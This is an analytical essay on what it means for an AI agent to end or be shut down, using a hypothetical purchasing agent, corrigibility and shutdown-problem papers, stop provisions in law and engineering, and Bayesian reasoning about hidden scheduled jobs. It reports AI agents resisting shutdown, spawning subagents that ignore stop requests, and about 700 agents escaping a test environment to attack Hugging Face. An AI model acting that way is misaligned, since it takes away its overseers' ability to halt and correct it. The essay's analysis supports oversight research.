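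A critical post, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. The objection matters to someone worried about harming the purchasing agent, because she may agree that a thread has ended and still not know whether anything that could have experiences has ended with it.

Asking the system what it is will not settle the question. *The Artificial Self* describes current AI identities as incoherent and malleable. If an AI identifies with a persona or a family of models, retiring one set of weights would be more like growing older than dying. Telling an AI to adopt a different scale of identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

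The agent may also be a group, like the swarm in Arbel and colleagues' example of the neighbour's network. They would count agents by looking for coherent sets of goals, but acknowledge that such sets are very hard to find in a swarm. If the purchasing agent is a group, ending its main process removes only one member.

### Survival as a company

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these problems with a legal entity called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI system would have to present a secure digital key to act on the A-corp's behalf. Whoever held the main key could give other systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.

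Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps, companies controlled by AI systems, to develop stable goals. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve anything, so a system that controls a company has reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. Companies that share control badly would waste their resources and go out of business. An A-corp could therefore behave like a single agent even as the systems inside it changed.

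Under this proposal, an AI agent survives as long as its company does. Ending one instance of Claude would not be a shutdown if the company continued, but dissolving the company would be, even if somebody still had the weights. Arbel and colleagues compare weights in a folder, with no resources to run them, to DNA in a test tube.

The paper describes its proposal as "not a complete solution to defining shutdown". An AI instance may care about its own existence as well as the company's, and may then resist being turned off even though the company would continue. The paper claims that the proposal is precise, because the law determines whether a company still exists.

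The proposal has strange results as an account of when an agent ends. Suppose the purchasing agent had such a company. In ERASED, the company would still be on the register with money in the bank, so the agent would count as having survived even though nothing was left to run. In PARTLY STOPPED, dissolving the company would count as a shutdown even though both subagents were still calling the model and trying to place orders. Suppliers who checked the subagents' credentials would refuse the orders, but others might not. The company would still be useful to a court, because it could pay for the nine thousand unwanted chairs whatever had happened to the subagent that ordered them.

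A company that paid for its own computing would also give the agent something like a viability region. Suppose the company has £3,000, spends £100 a day on servers and earns £60 a day in fees. It will run out of money in 75 days, so in McShaffrey and colleagues' terms its state is only transiently viable. If better notes on suppliers raised its income to £100 a day, the company could continue indefinitely, and the notes would have value by a measure like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's. The limit would still depend partly on other people, since the server owner might let the company run up a debt.

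### When a conversation ends

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations with users. According to Anthropic, Claude should do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when a user explicitly asks. Anthropic presented the change as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. In *Claude's Right to Die?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue that the change was a moral error because ending a conversation could be akin to unintended suicide.

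Ending a conversation raises a worry about loss only if Claude is an instance or a thread that exists in that single conversation, since the model itself loses nothing.

An ended conversation may be less final than a death. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that users cannot send further messages in an ended thread, but they can still open it and can edit and retry earlier messages. The record therefore survives, and a new branch can continue the conversation from an earlier point, without whatever came after that point.

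A conversation also stops when a user closes the window and never returns. If ending a thread is like a death, these endings seem to be deaths too, and there must be far more of them than endings Claude chooses. The thread loses the same thing in both cases, although one could argue that only the endings Claude chooses are relevant to Anthropic's policy, because suicide is something one does to oneself.

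### What the weights preserve

Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its models, a commitment Arbel and colleagues mentioned in 2026. Preserving weights does not mean running them, so a retired model is in much the same position as the model in STORED.

Preserved weights keep the model's general abilities and dispositions. Given the same context, the model will produce each possible reply with the same probability as before, so anyone who has also kept the context of a conversation can resume it. A server may discard its working data after each reply and recompute it from the text when the next message arrives. Resuming an old conversation is then much like continuing a current one, except that the gap between messages is longer.

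The weights cannot restore a particular agent without its transcript and notes. If the firm kept its model but deleted the purchasing agent's memory, a new instance could compare quotes and plan a series of purchases as well as the old one, but it would have no record that one supplier always delivers late or that the new office needs furniture by March.

Arbel and colleagues argue that a promise to preserve something can persuade an AI to accept shutdown only if the thing preserved shares its goals. The purchasing agent's deadline for the furniture is recorded only in its notes, not in its weights. If the agent resisted shutdown to meet that deadline, a promise to keep the weights would give it no reason to stop resisting, but a promise to keep the notes and hand them to a new instance might.

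Memory takes up very little space. A record of 30,000 tokens is roughly 120 kilobytes of text, while a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, more than a million times as much. Privacy is a more serious obstacle to keeping every conversation, because conversations contain users' personal information. A company that promised to keep them all would have to refuse users who asked it to delete theirs.

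If the firm instead deletes the weights and keeps the memory, another model can read the notes and continue the work. The agent may survive this on Chalmers's view, but it cannot on a view that identifies the agent with the model.

### Verdicts on STORED and ERASED

The table shows what has happened to each candidate in the two states and in the case where the firm turns everything off and keeps only the weights. The last row assumes the agent has a company of the kind Arbel and colleagues propose.

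| Candidate | STORED | Only the weights kept | ERASED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Kept, not running | Kept, not running | Gone |
| Hardware running the model | No longer running it | No longer running it | No longer running it |
| Virtual instance | Halted; someone could resume it | Gone | Gone |
| Thread | Halted; another model could also continue it | Gone | Gone |
| Character | Could return, if the restored system behaves the same way | Could return in part, as far as it came from the weights | Gone |
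| Group | Could restart, if the backup covers every member's context | Gone, though its members' abilities remain | Gone |
| Company | Still exists | Still exists | Still exists |

Even in ERASED, the suppliers still have the agent's emails, from which another model could perhaps reconstruct parts of the thread.

Every candidate except the company has ended by the time the system is in ERASED, but some may have ended earlier. McShaffrey and colleagues cite the cell biologist Shai Shaham's remark that sometimes the only way to know a cell has died seems to be making sure it is completely gone. They add that this test can date the death much too late. Similarly, if the firm turned the purchasing agent off in May and deleted the backup in October, someone who identifies the agent with a running process would say it ended in May.

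## What counts as shut down, and what evidence shows it

Shutting down a system and ending an agent are different events, and either can happen without the other. Almost everyone would agree that the firm shut the agent down in May, but people may disagree about whether the agent ended then or in October.

In PAUSED, nothing is running, so the operator could fairly report that she has shut the system down. But the system has kept all its abilities, so on the capacity view it is still an agent. In DEGRADED, the system falls below Ferreira's minimum for an agent, but it isn't shut down, because its server still answers requests and its script still buys paper every night. The operator therefore needs an account of shutdown that is separate from the account of agency.

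### What theorists mean by shutdown

Most theoretical work on shutdown is about designing an agent that will not resist it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then acts once more. The paper takes as given a rule that identifies which of the possible final actions count as shutting down. If the button has been pressed, the agent gets a high score for any of these actions and a low score for anything else.

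Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume the programmers could write such a rule. An agent that runs on one computer and has hardly touched the outside world could suspend itself to disk and turn off the power. But an agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it lets go of the heavy machinery at once. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days after the programmers told it to stop.

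*Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes shutdown as the AI suspending itself safely to disk. By that description, a pause in which the system loses nothing can count as a shutdown.

Whether a pause counts as shutdown matters in practice for Thornley's proposal in *The Shutdown Problem*. Thornley's button sends a signal that makes the agent shut down immediately. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that they will not give up anything to hasten or delay shutdown. They can still have preferences between trajectories of the same length, and these preferences make them useful.

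Suppose the operator may suspend the purchasing agent this weekend, and will retire it in June either way. If the suspension counts as a shutdown, it shortens the trajectory, and the agent will not spend resources to avoid it. If only the retirement counts as a shutdown, the trajectories with and without the suspension have the same length. The agent may then prefer to work through the weekend, and the principle does not rule out spending resources to avoid the suspension.

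In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, so they need a definition of shutdown that an AI could pursue. People would remove barriers to the AI's shutdown once it had done useful work. One definition they suggest is that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold. They also consider defining shutdown so that an agent that has shut down no longer exists. An agent could then never wrongly believe that it had shut down, since anything that has beliefs exists. PAUSED counts as shut down under the threshold definition, but not under the second definition if the agent survives the pause.

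The threshold is easy to measure but badly suited to the purchasing agent. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token it produces. The nightly script might need only a few thousand to compare the firm's stock with its minimum levels. Any threshold low enough to detect the script would also detect the computer's clock, and with a higher one, the system would count as shut down while it was spending money. IDLE would probably count as shut down too, although the next request would start it working.

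If an AI has the goal of being shut down, the definition of shutdown can also fail in stranger ways. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI might regard itself as identical with all its copies, and try to destroy the whole world to make sure every part of itself had shut down. They also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An AI that wanted to shut down temporarily might first set up defences so that people couldn't permanently disable it while it was off.

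### Subagents and other delegated work

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make shutdown an event that the agent may be unable to bring about. In their model, the AI makes a decision $D_1$, a person makes a request $H$, the AI makes a second decision $D_2$, and the variable $S$ records whether it has shut down. $H=0$ is a request to shut down, and $S=0$ means that the system and any subagents have done so. They call a policy $\pi$ obedient if

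$$P^{\pi}(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1,$$

so that the system always shuts down if somebody makes the request.

Separating $D_2$ from $S$ allows for an AI that decides to obey but fails to shut down, because at $D_1$ it created subagents that ignore the request. It also allows for an AI that shuts down regardless of its decision, because somebody pulls the plug. In PARTLY STOPPED, the main process has ended but $S$ is not 0, because both subagents are still placing orders.

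Control requires more than obedience, because an agent could obey every request and still make stopping it too harmful. For example, the purchasing agent could cancel the firm's standing contracts, so that the stockroom would be empty a day after the agent stopped. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the agent to be "cautious", meaning that the expected result of shutting it down is never worse than neutral.

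The definition of $S$ covers subagents, but the nightly script is not an agent. If the operator ended the model and both subagents but forgot the script, someone who read the definition literally could report that $S=0$. The definition works for this firm only if "the AI system" includes everything the agent started.

Soares and colleagues have an example that covers this kind of delegated work. Their agent writes software to control the heavy machinery on its building site, and it could design that software to halt safely when somebody presses the button. They show that one well-known proposal, utility indifference, gives it no reason to do so. The proposal adjusts the agent's score so that it expects the same amount whether or not anyone presses the button. If $U_N$ is the score for ordinary work, $U_S$ the score for shutting down properly, and $a$ the agent's first action, then the agent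 receives, after a press, $U_S$ plus a correction:

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a].$$

Suppose the purchasing agent, when writing its script, can include a line that checks for a stop signal before each order. The check costs £1 of computing time, so the script earns the firm £499 with it and £500 without it. If the script keeps running after somebody presses the button, it does £10,000 of damage. Without the check, the agent's expected score after a press is $-10{,}000+(500+10{,}000)=500$. With the check, it is $0+499=499$. The agent leaves the check out, however large the damage, because the correction cancels the damage in its score.

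Carey and Everitt report that a later variant, causal indifference, gives an agent reason to prepare for a stop and to avoid creating subagents that would ignore one. Thornley lists subagents as an unsettled issue and expects that agents will need training to create only subagents that people can correct. An agent may therefore be willing to stop without having arranged for its delegated work to stop too.

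### Stopping in law and engineering

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a "halt in a safe state". The phrase describes the system's condition after the stop. PAUSED has halted, but it may not be in a safe state if the firm has paid for the office chairs and nobody has confirmed a delivery address. The legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the Act does not specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or when the system may run again.

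California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training, the model itself, and every derivative of it, as far as the developer controlled them. A copy that someone else controlled could keep running after a full shutdown, and so could a script that never called the model, because such a script is neither a model nor a derivative of one.

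Engineers have classified stops for much longer. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which extend fairly naturally to the purchasing agent.

| Category | A machine | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | End every process, even in the middle of an order |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under control, then cut the power | Finish or cancel the current order, save the notes, then end every process |
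| 2 | Bring the machine to rest under control and leave the power on | Finish or cancel the current order, then hold every process in memory |

The standard counts all three categories as stops but allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The same distinction would help the operator. A suspended system has stopped, but if she is worried about what it might do next, she should not leave it in a state where a single command can restart it.

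Category 0 is not always the safest choice. Perez compares an escalator, which anyone may stop at once, with a chemical plant, where cutting the power without considering what is in the reactor can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. American law therefore requires plants to assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. Perez sees a similar problem in AI agents, since a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to resolve each of them. For example, the purchasing agent may have emailed a supplier to say that payment will follow, and ending the agent's processes does not withdraw that email.

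Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The last two matter a great deal when someone may want to restart the system.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. His copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether stopping it would have been feasible. The possible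 stops were an automatic cutoff inside the system, a private decision such as withdrawing a product, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, and an order from a government body.

Perez removed the incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In about 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked legal authority to intervene, while those involving physical harms and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems.

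The classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but in most incidents nothing stopped the system, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Those two figures imply that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.32, so the findings about what was missing are less reliable than the 80% figure suggests.

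Perez fixed the questions before the models classified anything and registered the rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole set. However, he wrote those rules after looking at disagreements in a sample of 200 incidents. The database includes only publicly reported incidents. A company that quietly stops a faulty system before anyone notices is unlikely to appear in it, so the true share of faulty systems that nobody stops could be lower than the share in the database. News reports may also leave out a stop that happened.

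The study counts a withdrawn product or a blocked account as a stop, even if the system behind it is intact and running elsewhere. So it does not measure how often anyone shuts down an AI system in the stricter senses above.

### Two models that nobody outside could use

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required the company to disable both models for every customer. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

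Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which does not require stopping the models, though headlines described this as a shutdown. The directive was about who could use them. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. It also did not forbid an American employee of Anthropic to run either model. The company kept the weights, trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government, and restored access in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

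A customer cannot easily see the difference. Suppose the firm had rented Fable 5 for its purchasing agent instead of training its own model. On the evening of 12 June, every call to the model would have failed, but the script would still have bought paper that night. The firm's system would have resembled DEGRADED, although nothing had damaged the model.

The firm could have had its agent planning again within minutes by switching to another Anthropic model, because the others were unaffected. Whether that would be the same agent depends on what one counts as the agent. Either way, the firm's system could have resumed buying while the government's order was fully in force. An order against a model reliably stops a system only if the system cannot switch to another model.

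Blocking an AI system from the computers it is attacking is also only a partial stop. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, Hugging Face could see that the attack on its machines had ended but could not check whether the agents had stopped running.

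### Why silence is weak evidence

The difficulty is an old one in computer science. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson, 1985) considers processes that communicate over a network with no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a process may run. When one process goes silent, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. They may wait forever for a reply, but if they carry on without one, a slow process may later act on a different decision. The paper proves that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in such a network if even one process may crash.

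Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), asked how much help processes would need to reach agreement. They gave each process a detector that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed and can revise the list. A detector might suspect any process that stays silent for a second, then extend the limit to two seconds if that process turns out to be running. They showed that agreement is possible even if the detectors make many mistakes, provided that most processes keep working, the detectors eventually suspect every crashed process, and at some point they stop suspecting at least one working process.

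Time limits help detect failures in the purchasing agent's server. If it normally replies within a second and hasn't replied for an hour, it has probably failed. Time limits are much less useful for a scheduled job, which may produce no output for weeks while working as intended.

Suppose the operator has ended the main process and both subagents and taken the script off the schedule. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent also scheduled some other job that she doesn't know about. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the job would wake at random times, every $m$ days on average, and that she would notice if it did. The probability that it stays silent for $t$ days is $e^{-t/m}$. If there is no job, silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a job is still scheduled after $t$ silent days is

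$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-t/m}}{0.2\,e^{-t/m}+0.8}.$$

| Length of silence | If the job wakes once a day on average | If it wakes once in 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 72 hours | 1% | 18% |
| 7 days | 0.02% | 17% |
| 30 days | Practically 0 | 8% |
| 96 days | Practically 0 | 1% |

Three days without activity almost rule out a daily job but hardly affect the chance of a monthly one. The operator would have to wait more than three months to be as confident about the monthly job as she is about the daily one by Monday.

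Real schedules are usually regular. If a job runs exactly once every 30 days and she doesn't know the date, the probability after 72 hours is still about 18%, but after 30 days of silence it is zero. Other jobs have no schedule, and one that runs when a contract expires could stay silent for years.

She also has to consider what she would notice, because a job can run every night without placing an order if nothing is running short. If it orders on one night in ten on average and she watches only the firm's bank account, the chance that it still exists after 72 hours with no sign of an order is about 16% rather than 1%.

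Revoking the payment credentials is probably the first thing she should do, but it makes this evidence weaker. The account will then show no new payments whether or not a job is still trying to spend from it. To find out whether one is, she has to watch for refused payments.

### What inspection adds

The operator can look for the job directly by listing the scheduled tasks and running processes on each machine. Suppose her inspection would find a job 95% of the time if there were one. If she finds nothing, the probability that a job remains falls from 20% to

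$$\frac{0.2\times 0.05}{0.2\times 0.05+0.8}\approx 1\%.$$

For a daily job, an inspection that finds no job is about as informative as three days of silence. For a monthly job, it is as informative as 90 days of silence, because an inspection can find an idle job as easily as a running one.

Inspecting the same machine a second time does not reduce the probability by the same factor. If she missed the job because the agent put it on a server she has never heard of, she will miss it again. She would do better to search somewhere else, starting with the records of what the agent did. An agent needs some account or credential to schedule a job elsewhere, so the logs of those accounts may reveal machines missing from her list.

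She can also provoke a response instead of waiting for one. If she reports to the stock system that the paper has run out, any job that reorders paper should try to buy more the next time it checks. Because the credentials are revoked, the purchase would fail, and the refused payment would reveal the job.

Some AI models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, so a system's own report that it has stopped is not enough evidence that it has. But a system may fail to stop without resisting shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a lemonade stand on top of the shutdown button only because that is the best place to sell lemonade.

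Perez points out that people can stop the program that carries out a model's output by ordinary means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection. Engineers can therefore set things up so that silence does show that the spending has stopped. For instance, the payment provider could issue credentials that expire every hour unless the operator's own computer renews them. If that computer stops renewing them, nothing can spend from the account after an hour, even if the operator never finds the job. But this shows only that the system cannot pay for anything. It may still be running, and it could still send emails.

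### Which of the six states are shut down

The verdicts in the table assume that "the system" includes the script. They don't cover whether each state is reversible, because only one of the definitions above, on which the agent no longer exists, requires shutdown to be permanent.

| State | Have the system and its subagents stopped? | Is computing below a threshold? | Is it at a halt in a safe state? | Is there still an agent? |
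|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSED | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, with an order half finished | Yes, on the capacity view |
| IDLE | No, it is waiting for requests | Probably | No, the script is due tonight | Yes |
| DEGRADED | No | Probably, between requests | No | A weaker one, or none |
| PARTLY STOPPED | No | No | No | Yes |
| STORED | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no order was half finished | Disputed |
| ERASED | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | No |

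IDLE and PAUSED are both inactive, but IDLE will act on the next request and its script will run tonight, while PAUSED will do nothing until someone resumes it. A workable definition for the operator could therefore be that a system has shut down when neither it nor anything it started will act again unless a person decides to restart it. PAUSED, STORED and ERASED all meet this definition, and the operator can apply it without deciding whether the script is an agent.

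It still needs the condition about a safe state, because a system can shut down badly. If the operator pauses the agent after it has paid for the chairs but before it has arranged delivery, she has shut it down, but someone still has to arrange the delivery.

She may also want to know how easily someone could restart the system, which takes different evidence for each state that counts as shut down. For PAUSED, she has to check that every process is on hold and find out who can resume them. For STORED, she has to confirm that nothing is running and find out who can reach the backup. For ERASED, she has to show that no copy exists anywhere, which she cannot do by inspecting the machines she knows about.

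Regulators have the same problem when they order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on its users' photographs without proper consent. Perez notes that an outsider cannot readily confirm such a deletion, because anyone with access can copy the weights quickly. The Commission required a written statement from the company, sworn under penalty of perjury.
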